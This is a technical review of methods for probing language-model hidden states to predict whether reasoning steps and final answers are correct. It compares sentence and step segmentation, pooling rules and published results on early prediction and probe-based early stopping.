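Splitting text at full stops is unreliable when the text contains mathematics. A reader sees three sentences in this invented passage, the last of them a numbered item: "The walker covers 3.5 km an hour. Wait, the half-hour wait counts too. 1. Distance = 3.5 × 2 = 7 km". A program that cuts at every full stop produces six pieces, including "1." and "5 km an hour." A search for "wait" finds two matches, but only the first marks a change of direction.

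A workable procedure for sentences is as follows:

1. Keep the exact tokens that the model generated and record which characters each one covers. Cleaning the text and tokenising it again can shift every later position.
2. Mark formulas, code blocks, decimal numbers and common abbreviations as places where no cut may fall.
3. Cut after a full stop, question mark or exclamation mark that is followed by a space or a line break, and after the end of a displayed formula or list item.
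4. Join list numbers and other very short fragments to the text that follows them.
5. Find the token that contains the last character of each sentence, and store the hidden state there.
6. Read a sample of the cuts, and count how often each token occurs as the last one.

The final count is useful because a single token can span the end of a sentence and the whitespace after it. Many tokenisers have one token for a full stop followed by a blank line and a different one for a plain full stop. Positions meant to be comparable can therefore fall into two or three groups, and if wrong chains have more paragraph breaks, the probe can learn to recognise the breaks. Sentences that end in a formula add another group.

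Researchers build steps by joining sentences or paragraphs into larger blocks. Zhang and colleagues used blank lines and marker words to do this. *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) finds the last token of each step by pattern matching, which is practical when the task requires a fixed format. Subhnil and colleagues used a minimum length of 400 tokens, so their steps do not depend on a word list.

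Each way of splitting a reasoning chain has predictable failures. Blank lines surround displayed formulas, so a single derivation can become a dozen "steps". They also occur in the middle of program functions, and code has few sentence endings, so complete statements or functions are probably better units for code. A list may be one argument or ten separate cases. Marker words vary with the model and the language it writes in. *Oops, Wait* (2026) studied how the words that reasoning models produce right after a blank line relate to correct answers. Even "the" behaved differently in two models that probably share a base model, so a researcher should recheck a marker list for every new model.

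Unit boundaries are also harder to find while the model is still writing. After "3.", the program can't tell whether the sentence is over or the number will continue as "3.5", so it has to wait for the next token. When Zhang and colleagues merge a paragraph into the nearest piece with an answer, that piece may come later in the chain. This works for analysing finished chains, but a live monitor needs boundaries that depend only on the text so far. Long steps also delay the monitor. If it reads only at the end of a 400-token step, it can't flag an error near the beginning until almost 400 tokens later.

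### Four ways to pool

Suppose a unit has L tokens with hidden states h₁ to h_L, and the probe gives token j the score s_j = w·h_j + b before the sigmoid.

**Last-token pooling** uses only h_L. It needs the least storage and works well if the model has gathered the relevant information at the last token. If the boundary is wrong, the probe reads the wrong state and has no other tokens to compensate.

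**Mean pooling** gives the probe the average hidden state, (h₁ + … + h_L)/L. With a linear probe, this gives the same result as averaging the token scores s_j, which also show how much each token contributed. The results differ if each score passes through a sigmoid before averaging, which limits the influence of extreme scores. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) averages token scores partly so that the individual scores can be displayed as a heat map over the text.

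Lu and colleagues describe two weaknesses of plain averages. An average over the whole prefix hardly registers the current sentence once the chain is long. A 20-token sentence at the end of a 1,000-token prefix contributes 2% of the vector. Averaging only within the sentence avoids this, but it still gives little weight to information that arrives late. Their argument treats each hidden state as the previous token's state plus whatever is new. Under that assumption, something that first appears at token k is present in only the remaining L − k + 1 states, so its weight in the average is

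1 − (k − 1)/L

If each token's state were the previous state with something added, a plain average over a 25-token sentence would give information from the first token weight 1 and information from the last weight 0.04. This is only a rough picture, because each token's state starts from its own word. The proposed remedy is a weighted average in which the last token counts e (about 2.7) times as much as the first. For the same sentence, the last token then gets about 6% of the total weight, compared with 4% in a plain average, so the method is much closer to mean pooling than to last-token pooling.

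**Maximum pooling** comes in two forms that papers don't always distinguish. The researcher can take the highest token score, or take the maximum of each hidden-state entry across tokens and score the resulting vector. With the weights (2, −1) and b = −1 from the earlier example, the states (2, 1) and (1, 2) score 2 and −1, so the highest score is 2. The entry-by-entry maximum is (2, 2), which scores 1 and doesn't match either token's state. *Measuring Concept Content in Text from LLM Activations* (2026) uses the entry-by-entry form and notes that it preserves signals found in only a few tokens but is more sensitive to outliers.

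In the model with 25 tokens and independent noise, taking the highest token score as the sentence's score gives an AUROC of about 0.81 when two tokens carry the signal, compared with 0.71 for the mean. When the signal is spread evenly, the maximum gives only about 0.67, compared with 0.86 for the mean. Taking the maximum also gives longer sentences higher scores by chance, because the highest of 25 pure-noise scores is about 2.0 standard deviations above average and the highest of 100 is about 2.5. If the evidence consists of occasional signs of failure, the maximum is suitable for a probe trained to give failure a high score, and the minimum for one trained to give correctness a high score.

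Niu and colleagues compromise between the maximum and the mean of the token scores. They average the highest-scoring tenth of the tokens, rounded down, plus the next highest. For 25 tokens, that means the top 3. Training raises these top scores in false answers and lowers them in true ones, so the probe learns which tokens indicate a false answer from labels on whole answers, without anyone marking the false words.

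**Attention pooling** learns the weights. A second list of numbers, q, gives every token a relevance score q·h_j, and the softmax function turns these into weights that add up to 1:

a_j = exp(q·h_j)/(exp(q·h₁) + … + exp(q·h_L))

The probe then scores the weighted average a₁h₁ + … + a_L h_L. If three tokens have relevance scores of 2, 0 and 0, their weights are about 0.79, 0.11 and 0.11. This rule can approximate a mean when the signal is spread across tokens and a single-token reading when it is concentrated in one. However, the probe must learn a second set of 2,560 parameters from the same limited number of outcomes. The weights can also concentrate on too few tokens. *Parameterized Synthetic Text Generation with SimpleStories* (2025) probed small models trained on children's stories and found that softmax pooling often concentrated on a single token, although plain averages did poorly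 too.

### Designing a fair comparison

A comparison between tokens and sentences should use the same chains, label, layer, probe capacity and scoring unit, and vary only what the probe reads. Published comparisons often vary several of these at once. Ivanova, Tyagi and colleagues, for instance, built a set of tests for methods that analyse reasoning chains. Their linear probe reads the last token, their attention probe reads nearly the whole sequence, and a third probe takes maxima of features from a separate network. They gave each type the same number of tuning trials, which is a fair way to find the best complete method. But if the attention probe scores higher, we can't tell whether the extra positions or the extra parameters made the difference.

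*PoolBench* (Agarwal, 2026) shows a useful way to isolate the choice of pooling rule, although it tests ordinary text labelled for properties such as academic tone rather than reasoning chains. It compares 19 pooling rules on the same passages with the same linear probe. Most passages have between 300 and 500 tokens, and positive and negative examples drawn from the same original text differ in length by at most 25 tokens. Agarwal uses the layer where plain mean pooling does best on the training data, so the choice of layer does not favour a more elaborate rule that later wins. Because it could still favour mean pooling, Agarwal checked that the ranking was similar at other layers. One of the 19 rules turned out to be identical to mean pooling because a grammar parser had failed on every passage. Researchers can catch such errors by checking that two rules give different vectors.

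This design could test whether sentence ends are better places to read a reasoning chain than other tokens. The researcher splits each chain into sentences and labels every sentence with its chain's final outcome. One linear probe reads the last token of each sentence, and another reads a random token from the same sentence. Both have the same penalty options and produce one score per sentence. A third probe could read the mean of each sentence's hidden states, but comparing it with the random-token probe would measure the effect of pooling as well as position. To test the effect of training on every token, the researcher can train a probe on all tokens, average its scores within each sentence, and compare it with the mean-state probe on the same sentences. Each chain should have the same total weight in training, or the all-token probe will also learn more from long chains.

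Every probe has to be trained on the positions it will read. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) used a direction fitted at the last token to score all tokens, then took the highest score. In every case, this did worse than scoring the last token alone. The paper rightly concludes only that the direction does not transfer to other positions, since a direction fitted on all tokens might have done better.

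The layer is the hardest thing to hold constant when comparing pooling rules, because the best layer can depend on the rule and certainly depends on the model. In *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026), whose probe reads the last token of a chain, the best layer was a quarter of the way up in one model and almost at the top in another. Goel, Bandyopadhyay and Shenk (2026), in *The Knowing-Saying Gap*, choose the best combination of layer and pooling rule together, so the result for their selected probe doesn't show how much each choice contributed. Results for every rule at every layer would separate the two effects. If one rule scores higher at every layer, the choice of layer doesn't matter to the comparison. If the ranking changes between layers, the researcher can choose a layer for each rule on the validation questions, from the same list of candidates, and compare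 the chosen probes on the test questions.

Probing hidden states before the first layer runs helps check what pooling adds. At that point, the last token's state contains only that token, and Goel and colleagues found that last-token probes scored exactly 0.5. A mean-pooled state contains a rough record of all the words in the text. A mean-pooled probe can therefore gain an advantage from vocabulary alone, even if both probes use the same chains and labels.

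## What experiments show about tokens against sentences

It is hard to find an experiment that predicts eventual correctness and changes only the unit (token or sentence). The nearest ones predict something else, such as whether a step is valid, or change the reading position along with the unit.

### Steps against tokens in ReProbe

Ni, Fadeeva and colleagues (2025), in *ReProbe*, came closest. Their probe flags wrong steps while a model reasons. It is itself a small transformer, with fewer than 10 million parameters, and it scores a step in four stages:

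1. It takes each token's hidden states from all layers and compresses them into one shorter vector.
2. Its own transformer layers let the tokens' vectors draw on one another.
3. It averages the resulting vectors over the tokens of the step.
4. A small classifier turns the average into one probability for the step.

They also trained two token-level versions of the probe on the same kind of hidden states, with step labels from the same judge, DeepSeek-R1. In both, every token of a wrong step counts as wrong. One keeps the transformer layers, and the other replaces them with a single linear layer. The step-level probe did better than both.

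The token-level version with transformer layers is the more useful comparison because it differs from the step-level probe mainly in where the label applies. The linear version differs in two ways, so its worse result is less informative. The step-level probe has to get only the average right, so it can ignore uninformative words. Training penalises the token-level version for every token of a wrong step that it fails to flag, including words the model wrote before making the mistake.

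Neither token-level version had labels for the particular tokens that were wrong. The result is therefore evidence against copying a step's label to its tokens, but it doesn't show whether a probe with better labels could read tokens well. It also suggests that copying the outcome of a whole chain to thousands of tokens would cause more trouble than copying a label within one step, though the experiment tested only step validity.

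### Step probes against process reward models

Most of the *ReProbe* experiments compare the step-level probe with process reward models, which have 1.5 to 8 billion parameters and read only the text. Both methods score steps, so these results show how well a probe works on steps but not whether it would work better on another unit.

Ni and colleagues trained the probe on about 32,000 solutions to 10,800 mathematics problems. They measured how well it found wrong steps by the area under the precision-recall curve, which is high when a probe can find most of the wrong steps without flagging many good ones. Random scores get roughly the share of steps that are wrong, so the baseline is usually well below 0.5. These are the averages for Qwen3-8B, with the strongest of the process reward models for comparison:

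| Scorer | Mathematics | Planning and general questions | All datasets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 0.129 | 0.368 | 0.278 |
| Process reward model, 7 billion parameters | 0.514 | 0.595 | 0.565 |
| Hidden-state probe, labels from DeepSeek-R1 | 0.488 | 0.639 | 0.582 |
| Hidden-state probe, labels from Qwen3-8B itself | 0.498 | 0.667 | 0.604 |

The probe was slightly worse on mathematics, which the process reward model was trained on, and better elsewhere. But the two methods differ in their training as well as their inputs. The probe was trained on the same model that it was later used to evaluate, while the process reward models were trained on other data with other kinds of labels. Using DeepSeek-R1 to label both the probe's training steps and the test steps can't explain the result, because the self-labelled probe scored higher.

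In these tests, Qwen3-8B was prompted to write each step on its own line. Reasoning models in their native thinking mode don't follow such a format, so Ni and colleagues treated every sentence in those models' output as a step. With Qwen3-1.7B, the probe scored 0.447 and the best process reward model 0.427. With Qwen3-32B, the probe scored 0.585 and the reward model 0.613. This deficit comes entirely from GSM8K, a set of grade-school arithmetic problems, where the probe scored 0.535 and the reward model 0.930. Sentences are therefore a workable unit for finding invalid reasoning in free-form chains, although performance can vary a lot between datasets.

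Scoring steps accurately helped only a little in choosing chains with correct final answers. Ni and colleagues sampled up to ten chains per problem from Qwen3-8B and had each method pick one. A single chain was correct 59.8% of the time on average, and picking a correct chain whenever one was available would have reached 72.1%. The two hidden-state probes reached 61.9% and 62.3%, and the best process reward models reached 61.5%. Step validity and final correctness are different labels, so a probe that predicts step validity well may add little to predicting whether the final answer is correct.

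### The last token or the whole prompt

Goel and colleagues compared last-token states with mean-pooled states in five models. They generated 500 arithmetic problems, each with two to four linked parts, and included the answer to an earlier part in the prompt. In some versions, they silently corrupted this answer, for instance by adding 1, multiplying by 10 or changing the unit. A linear probe then classified prompts as clean or corrupted. The table gives the AUROC at the best layer for each rule.

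| Model | Last token | Mean over all tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.985 | 0.980 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.993 | 0.997 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.994 | 0.990 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.990 | 0.993 |
| Qwen3-4B, thinking mode | 0.989 | 0.989 |

Each pooling rule scores higher on two of the five models, and they tie on the fifth. The largest gap is 0.005. Another run in the same paper gave 0.995 for the last-token probe on Llama-3.2-3B, at the layer where the table reports 0.985. That difference between runs is twice the largest gap between the rules. The task was also too easy to separate the rules, because a probe that scores 0.99 has almost no room to improve.

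Mean pooling had a clear advantage only before the first layer runs, when the last token's state is uninformative. At that point the mean-pooled probe on Qwen2.5-3B already reached about 0.91. This may simply reflect vocabulary, since wrong answers change the mix of numbers and units in the prompt. The paper instead attributes the score to tokens that come after the network has processed the wrong answer, but no layer has processed anything yet. Vocabulary could also explain some of what a mean-pooled probe finds in later layers.

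The label in these experiments is whether an error was inserted. When Goel and colleagues used the same probe to predict whether the error would spoil the final answer, its AUROC was between 0.47 and 0.53, about chance. They counted an answer as spoiled only if the model solved the problem without the inserted error. The models solved at most 31% of the problems even on clean prompts, so there can't have been many such cases. The probe was also trained to detect errors, and one trained on outcomes might have done better.

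The same study also tested pooling across steps. For each problem, Goel and colleagues computed the probe's highest score on any part and the share of parts where the score passed a threshold. They preregistered the prediction that the share would forecast failure better than the highest score, but neither measure forecast failure in any model. One likely reason is that the probe was saturated. In the experiments that used it as a live monitor, it fired on 96% to 100% of the corrupted problems, which leaves little variation in either measure.

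### Five rules and 89 chains

*Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* labels each chain by whether it reaches the right final answer, which is the label that matters for forecasting. The paper scores the same 89 chains in five ways, all of them solutions that Qwen2.5-3B wrote to competition problems. The probe gives likely failures a high score, so the maximum over steps picks out the most suspicious step.

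| What the rule uses | AUROC | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| First step only | 0.787 | 0.634 to 0.840 |
| Last step only | 0.754 | – |
| Maximum over steps | 0.800 | 0.696 to 0.883 |
| Mean over steps | 0.827 | – |
| Last token of the whole chain | 0.800 | – |

It is tempting to conclude that averaging over steps works best, but 89 chains are too few for any ranking. The interval for the maximum is 0.187 wide, which implies a standard error of about 0.048. All five rules use the same chains, so their sampling errors partly rise and fall together, and this shared part cancels when we compare them. If the errors of any two rules have correlation r, the part that doesn't cancel has a standard deviation of

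0.048 × √(1 − r)

for each rule. Among five equally good rules, the highest and lowest results lie about 2.3 of these standard deviations apart on average. For r = 0.5, that makes a typical spread of 0.08 from chance alone. The observed spread, from 0.754 to 0.827, is 0.073. If the errors are more strongly related, with r = 0.8, the typical spread falls to 0.05, but about one experiment in twenty would still exceed 0.08.

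A study would need roughly 900 chains if r is 0.8, or 2,200 if r is 0.5, to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between 0.827 and 0.800 at the usual 5% significance level. These estimates assume that each chain answers a different question.

The table has other signs of instability. The interval for the first step extends 0.153 below the estimate but only 0.053 above it. The last step and the last token of the chain are at almost the same place in the text, yet their results differ by 0.046. In the paper's larger main test, on 200 other problems, the last-token probe for this model scored 0.953 instead of 0.800. The paper concludes that the first step captures 98% of full-chain performance, which is 0.787 divided by 0.800. The share is 63% (0.287/0.453) if we use the main test's score for the full chain and subtract the 0.5 expected from guessing from both scores.

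The data do support the weaker claim that a probe can read some information about the outcome from individual steps, whichever rule turns out to combine them best. Even the lower end of the first-step interval is well above 0.5, and the other rules presumably have similar margins of error.

### Many tokens at the end of an answer

A token-level probe trained on copied outcome labels can also work if it reads the right part of the text. In *Lightweight Latent Verifiers for Efficient Meta-Generation Strategies*, Piotrowski, Drzewakowski and colleagues (2025) built such a probe, LiLaVe, for finished solutions to mathematics problems. They stored the hidden states from five layers for the last 16 tokens of each Llama 3.1 8B solution, or 80 states per solution, and labelled every state by whether the final answer was correct. Five solutions to each of 1,000 training questions give 400,000 training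 rows per dataset.

The classifier is a set of decision trees, in which each new tree corrects the errors of the earlier ones. It scores each state separately, given the state's layer and position, and LiLaVe averages the 80 scores. LiLaVe's AUROC ranged from 0.78 to 0.93 across five test sets. A baseline that sums the log-probabilities of the last few tokens reached 0.63 to 0.81, even though Piotrowski and colleagues chose the best number of tokens for it on each dataset.

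The design avoids the usual weaknesses of token-level training in several ways. By the last 16 tokens, the model has generally finished calculating and is stating its result, so no training row comes from the start of a chain, when the outcome is still open. The classifier is given each token's position, so it doesn't need one rule that fits every token. The signal may also be fairly even over such a short stretch. Piotrowski and colleagues tried the minimum, maximum and mean of the scores and found that the mean worked best, as the pooling arithmetic predicts for evenly spread evidence.

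The experiment doesn't show that 16 tokens are the right unit for an unfinished chain, where the probe must be applied before the model states its answer. It also gives a reason not to compare AUROCs between papers. Piotrowski and colleagues trained classifiers on GSM8K solutions sampled at a temperature of 1.1, which makes the model choose less probable words more often. The classifiers averaged an AUROC of 0.91 on new solutions sampled at the same temperature, but 0.79 on greedy solutions (temperature 0). That 0.12 difference is larger than the spread among the five rules for Qwen2.5-3B. If one paper reports 0.85 for sentences and another 0.80 for tokens, the sampling settings alone could explain the gap.

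With attention pooling, a probe can also learn how much weight to give each token, and EleutherAI's *attention probes* can learn several sets of these weights at once. Ivanova, Tyagi and colleagues used attention probes and last-token linear probes as baselines on nine tasks, each with a second test set that differs in kind from the training data. This difference matters more for attention probes, which may learn to rely on a word that identifies the right class only in the training data. On the second test sets, the probes often did better than language models that read the chain with no examples or only a few, but so did a classifier that only counts words. When an attention probe beats a last-token probe, the gain may therefore come from vocabulary, as it can for a mean-pooled probe.

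### Where single tokens succeed

The forum experiment *try training token level probes* trained a linear probe on more precise labels. Claude Haiku, a small model from Anthropic, marked exactly which tokens made a statement false. Those tokens received the label 1, and all others, including the rest of the false statement, received 0. On new statements, the probe mostly gave high scores only to the decisive wrong words, although it failed on examples about Warsaw and Sofia. The results are a set of displayed examples, so they show that the method can work but not how often. A monitoring system could use the token scores to ask the model about specific words, whereas a sentence score would only identify which sentence to question.

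Two studies of reasoning chains also read single tokens successfully. Zhang and colleagues usually read the last token of a piece containing an intermediate answer, so the claim the probe judged was already complete. Nwadike and colleagues trained a model with only 3 million parameters to solve arithmetic puzzles in a rigid format, where every token in a move has a known role, such as the first number, the operator or the result. They trained a separate probe for each role, on about 115,000 chains in total, and the AUROC for the final answer reached about 0.94 by the end of a chain.

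They also found that the probe directions at different positions were most similar inside individual attention heads, the separate parts of an attention module, and less similar in the hidden states that most probes read. A single probe for all tokens would have to use one direction for every position, despite these differences. Separate probes avoid this, but they need a format in which a program can identify each token's role.

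In all the token-level successes, the relevant evidence is in a few identifiable tokens. The labelling model marks the false word, another program finds the intermediate answer, and the puzzle format fixes where each result appears. The errors that Goel and colleagues inserted are also confined to identifiable tokens. They plotted the probe's score on a running average of the hidden states for three corrupted problems, and each time the score passed the threshold once the wrong number entered the average.

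A failing chain often has no such token. A model may choose an unsuitable method and still write only correct numbers. Mathematical tokens may also be the wrong ones to read. In the copying experiment by Mehrafarin and colleagues, states from these tokens more often led the model to write text close to a final answer, but this text was rarely right. Some states from failed chains still helped the model reach the right answer. A probe that reads only the numbers in a chain could miss information stored at the words around them.

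### Matching the unit to the error

Probing single tokens is reasonable when the error is a particular word or number and the training labels mark it. Most of the evidence that probes can mark false words comes from finished statements. In reasoning chains, the evidence is better for complete intermediate answers, where the probe can read the answer's last token.

For detecting invalid reasoning, the evidence best supports using steps as the unit. One experiment kept the hidden states and labelling method constant and found that step labels worked better than labels copied to tokens. Sentences can replace steps when the chain has no fixed format, but no experiment described above compares sentences with longer steps on the same chains.

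The evidence suggests that reading hidden states by step helps predict eventual correctness, but it doesn't show that steps work better than other units. A researcher can therefore reasonably choose the unit by how much storage it needs. Storing every token's hidden state for 1,000 chains of 1,000 tokens each, with 2,560 entries per state and two bytes per entry, takes about 5 gigabytes per layer. With sentences of 25 tokens, storing only the sentence ends takes 0.2 gigabytes. This makes it practical to store all the layers and many more questions, which should help a probe more than any difference between pooling rules measured so far. Keeping every token's state for a small set of validation chains is still worthwhile, because it lets the researcher check whether the sentence ends are missing something.

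## How early in a chain success can be predicted

A probe can predict success better than chance before the model writes any tokens. At that point the hidden states depend only on the question, and a classifier that reads just the question's text sometimes does nearly as well. As the chain goes on, the predictions improve less than one might expect until the model is close to writing an answer.

### Before the first token

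In *No Answer Needed*, Moreno Cencerrado, Padrés Masdemont and colleagues (2025) read the hidden state at the last token of the question in six open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. Their probe's direction was the difference between the average state for questions the model later answered correctly and the average state for those it got wrong. They computed this direction from trivia questions and tested it on other subjects.

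| Test questions | AUROC across the six models |
|---|---|
| New trivia questions | 0.73 to 0.83 |
| Which country a city is in | 0.73 to 0.88 |
| Birth years of notable people | 0.68 to 0.83 |
| Olympic gold medals | 0.59 to 0.77 |
| Simple arithmetic ("What is 5 plus 2?") | 0.78 to 0.86 |
| GSM8K word problems | 0.50 to 0.60 |

Trivia favours early prediction because success depends mostly on whether the model has stored a fact, which nothing it writes will change. The most extreme scores fit this explanation. For one model, the highest-scoring correct answers were the birth years of Darwin and Einstein, while questions it answered with "I don't know" tended to score lowest. The direction seems to measure something like familiarity. A classifier trained on a numerical summary of the question's text ranked new trivia questions better than the direction did for five of the six models, but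 it usually did worse on the other subjects.

The trivia direction's failure on GSM8K is weaker evidence about reasoning chains than it seems. The models solved only 11% to 44% of these problems. R1-Distill-Qwen-32B solved 44%, but when Zhang and colleagues let the same model reason at length, 84% of its intermediate answers on GSM8K were right. The models in the trivia study therefore probably wrote little or no working. The layer was also chosen using trivia questions, and a different layer would have raised the largest model's AUROC from 0.50 to 0.63. Directions trained on GSM8K itself reached 65% to 67% accuracy. This figure is apparently the average of the accuracy on right answers and the accuracy on wrong ones, since always predicting failure would have been right 89% of the time for one model. The question's hidden state therefore carries some information about success in mathematics,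 but the trivia direction misses most of it.

In *Knowing Before Saying*, Afzal, Matthes and colleagues (2025) trained non-linear probes directly on mathematics, with 10,000 training and 1,000 test problems for each model and dataset pair. Half of the solutions in each set were right, so guessing gives 50% accuracy. For comparison, they trained BERT, an older language model often used to classify text, on the words alone. The table gives accuracy in percent.

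| Model and problems | BERT, question only | Probe, question only | Probe, 90% of the way | Probe, whole solution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, algebra | 53.5 | 60.0 | 65.7 | 69.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, olympiad | 69.1 | 76.4 | 73.8 | 75.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, Chinese school exams | 66.2 | 69.1 | 68.9 | 70.9 |
| Mistral-7B, algebra | 60.1 | 64.7 | 67.4 | 80.2 |
| Mistral-7B, olympiad | 68.8 | 71.8 | 75.5 | 75.9 |
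| Mistral-7B, Chinese school exams | 65.5 | 67.1 | 67.6 | 71.4 |

Before the first token is generated, the probe is 1.6 to 7.3 percentage points more accurate than BERT. An accuracy near 70% on 1,000 problems has a standard error of about 1.4 points, so the smallest differences could be due to chance. The comparison also favors the probe because it uses the best of 33 layers, apparently chosen by test accuracy.

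Reading the first nine tenths of the solution improves accuracy surprisingly little. The largest gain is 5.7 points, and in two cases accuracy falls slightly. The biggest jump, for Mistral on algebra, comes in the last tenth, where the model states its answer. Some of that jump probably reflects wording, since many of Mistral's failed solutions include a complaint that the question or the answer options must be faulty, and BERT's accuracy on the same problems also rose, from 60.1% to 71.8%, when it had the whole text.

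An early prediction of success doesn't mean that the model already has the answer. Afzal and colleagues interrupted Llama partway through 100 solutions per dataset and told it to answer immediately. When they interrupted it halfway through its olympiad solutions, only 28 of the 100 answers matched the ones it gave when allowed to finish. The instruction itself caused some of the mismatches, because only 57 answers matched even at 99% of the way through. Still, success was easiest to predict from the question on the olympiad problems, where the forced answers were also least stable. A probe that mainly detects how hard a question is for the model would produce this combination.

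### After four tokens

*Temporal Predictors of Outcome in Reasoning Language Models* reports an AUROC of 0.84 for a linear probe that predicted, after four tokens of reasoning, whether Qwen3-8B's final answer would be correct. The probe used the final layer's hidden states at the last four tokens of each prefix. The 1,500 problems came from MATH, a set of competition problems with difficulty levels from 1 to 5, and were split evenly between easy (levels 1 and 2) and hard (levels 4 and 5).

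Four tokens hold little more than an opening phrase, so the probe's information must come almost entirely from the question. A predictor that used only whether a problem was easy or hard would reach an AUROC of 0.77. Qwen3-8B solved 85.1% of the easy problems and 32.1% of the hard ones, which makes about 879 right answers, 73% of them to easy problems, and 621 wrong answers, 82% of them to hard problems. For a predictor that gives only two different scores, the AUROC is the average of these two shares.

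At four tokens, the probe's AUROC falls to 0.77 within the easy problems and 0.72 within the hard ones. Both are well above 0.5, so the hidden states contain information beyond whether a problem is easy or hard, although some of it may still reflect difficulty, since level 5 is harder than level 4. The gap between 0.77 and 0.72 is probably not meaningful. If the results come from a single test split, the easy test set has about 150 problems and only 22 failures, which gives a standard error of roughly 0.05. The rise to 0.84 and 0.76 at 32 tokens hints that the first lines of reasoning help a little, but it is probably not meaningful either, for the same reason.

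The paper compares its probe with a baseline that combines next-token uncertainty and prefix length, which reaches at most 0.59 at eight tokens. All prefixes are the same length at that point, so length can't help. A predictor that uses the question would be a harder test. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) finds that early hidden states add little across questions once the baseline includes difficulty, though they still separate two answers to the same question. The MATH experiments could not have shown this because, like the two studies of question-only probes, they used greedy decoding, which produced only one chain per question.

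### When short chains drop out

After the first hundred tokens or so, the AUROC on MATH declines. The set of chains also changes, because a chain that ended after 200 tokens has no hidden state at token 300, so the decline does not necessarily mean that the signal fades.

Suppose a model solves 90 of 100 easy problems, with chains shorter than 200 tokens, and 30 of 100 hard problems, with longer chains. A probe that responds only to difficulty has an AUROC of 0.81 at token 50, since 75% of the successes are easy and 87.5% of the failures are hard. At token 300 the AUROC drops to 0.5 without any change in the probe or the hidden states, because only the hard problems remain and they all have the same score.

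In the MATH experiment, the sample shrinks from 1,500 prefixes at four tokens to 566 at 512. Following one fixed group of chains from start to finish avoids this. When *Temporal Predictors of Outcome in Reasoning Language Models* follows a fixed group of longer chains, the early AUROC stays above 0.84, which supports its explanation that the decline comes from the changing sample. Measuring position as a percentage of chain length, as Afzal and colleagues did, also keeps every chain in the sample. But a chain's final length is unknown while it is being generated, so a live system can't determine when the chain is 10% complete.

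The model's 512-token output limit is a more serious problem. A chain appears in the 512-token sample only if it used the whole limit, so the 566 outputs in that sample had no room for a final answer after the reasoning. The paper doesn't explain how they were graded. If they were all counted as wrong, they make up 91% of the 621 wrong outputs, and "correct" largely means that the model finished within the limit. The share would be smaller if the grader accepted right answers that appeared inside an unfinished chain. Either way, following a fixed group of chains doesn't solve this problem, because the labels stay the same.

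A 512-token limit is tight for a reasoning model. In the MATH chains of another model with 8 billion parameters, Zhang and colleagues found that the text leading to a single intermediate answer averaged 615 tokens. Afzal and colleagues also set a 512-token limit, and Llama's olympiad solutions averaged 402 tokens, so some of the failures they recorded may be cut-off solutions too. A longer limit and a separate label for unfinished outputs both help. Zhang and colleagues allowed 30,000 tokens and discarded anything longer, which avoids labeling cut-off chains as failures but removes some of the chains that a monitor would most need to catch.

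### From one answer to the next

Later in a chain, the model starts to write down answers, and the probe can read the hidden state just after one. Zhang and colleagues studied this setting. They cut chains at marker words and used Gemini to label them, and their probe read the final layer at the last token of each piece. The table shows their results for R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a Llama model trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning chains.

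| Dataset | Test questions | Test pieces | Right answers in the training data | AUROC | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 1,317 | 11,228 | 71% | 0.82 | 0.05 |
| MATH | 491 | 3,380 | 77% | 0.84 | 0.03 |
| AIME | 30 | 323 | 35% | 0.80 | 0.10 |
| KnowLogic (logic puzzles) | 320 | 2,596 | 44% | 0.67 | 0.07 |

The AIME result is based on only 30 problems. For R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, the AUROC on AIME was above 0.9, but the test set was 104 pieces from 25 problems, and pieces from one chain are far from independent. Results were also weaker on logic puzzles for most of the larger models. Zhang and colleagues suggest this is because mathematics made up more of the models' training.

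They then applied the probe to earlier paragraphs, before the model had written the answer. On MATH, accuracy was 65% at 10% of the way through a piece, 69% at the halfway mark and 74% at 95%, and it peaked at 79% near the answer. Accuracy rose steeply over the first tenth, changed very little in the middle and rose again over the last tenth.

In the training data, 77% of pieces had right answers. If the test paragraphs have a similar mix, always predicting "right" would be more accurate than the probe everywhere except close to the answer. The earlier hidden states may still be informative, because the training gave extra weight to the rarer class, which can lower accuracy while helping the probe find wrong answers. The AUROC also rose as the chain progressed. The calibration error was lowest, at 0.03, around 60% of the way through, but a low calibration error doesn't show that the probe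 can predict success early. A probe that gave every prefix the overall success rate would be perfectly calibrated but couldn't tell prefixes apart.

The early signal may simply reflect whether the model's previous answer was right. The training chains contained about six pieces per problem, so the text before a piece usually includes an earlier answer. If the model is only checking that answer, the next one will often be the same. The start of a piece therefore usually has much more earlier work behind it than the first token of a chain.

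Zhang and colleagues ran the same test on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which doesn't produce long reasoning chains, and the probe did much worse on MATH. They suggest that training on long chains strengthens a model's ability to check itself, but much of the gap may come from the set-up. The Llama model produced one short solution per problem, so its probe had at most about 1,000 training examples, while the reasoning model's probe had 6,259. Zhang and colleagues also compared the probes on final answers alone, which makes the test targets more alike but leaves the difference in training data. With more training data, the LiLaVe probe of Piotrowski and colleagues worked well on an ordinary Llama model.

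### Stopping once the probe is confident

A probe that detects right answers can save computation by ending chains early. After each piece of a chain, it estimates the probability that the answer just written is right. If the estimate passes a threshold, the chain stops and that answer becomes final. Zhang and colleagues tried this with R1-Distill-Llama-8B on MATH, with a limit of 10,000 tokens per chain.

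| Stopping rule | Accuracy | Tokens saved |
|---|---|---|
| Run the whole chain | 88.6% | – |
| Stop at a probability of 0.90 | 88.6% | 19% |
| Stop at a probability of 0.85 | 88.2% | 24% |

The loss at a threshold of 0.85 is about two problems in 500. A threshold of 0.80 gave 87.4% accuracy, while stopping after a fixed number of answers gave about 82.5% for a similar number of tokens. The probe's advantage therefore doesn't come only from shortening chains that are generally too long.

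The 24% figure is still somewhat optimistic. Zhang and colleagues compared thresholds on the test problems themselves, and they applied the rule to finished chains that Gemini had already helped split into pieces. A live system would have to detect when the model has just given an answer. The researchers also didn't compare the probe with a rule that needs no hidden states, such as stopping when the same answer comes up twice.

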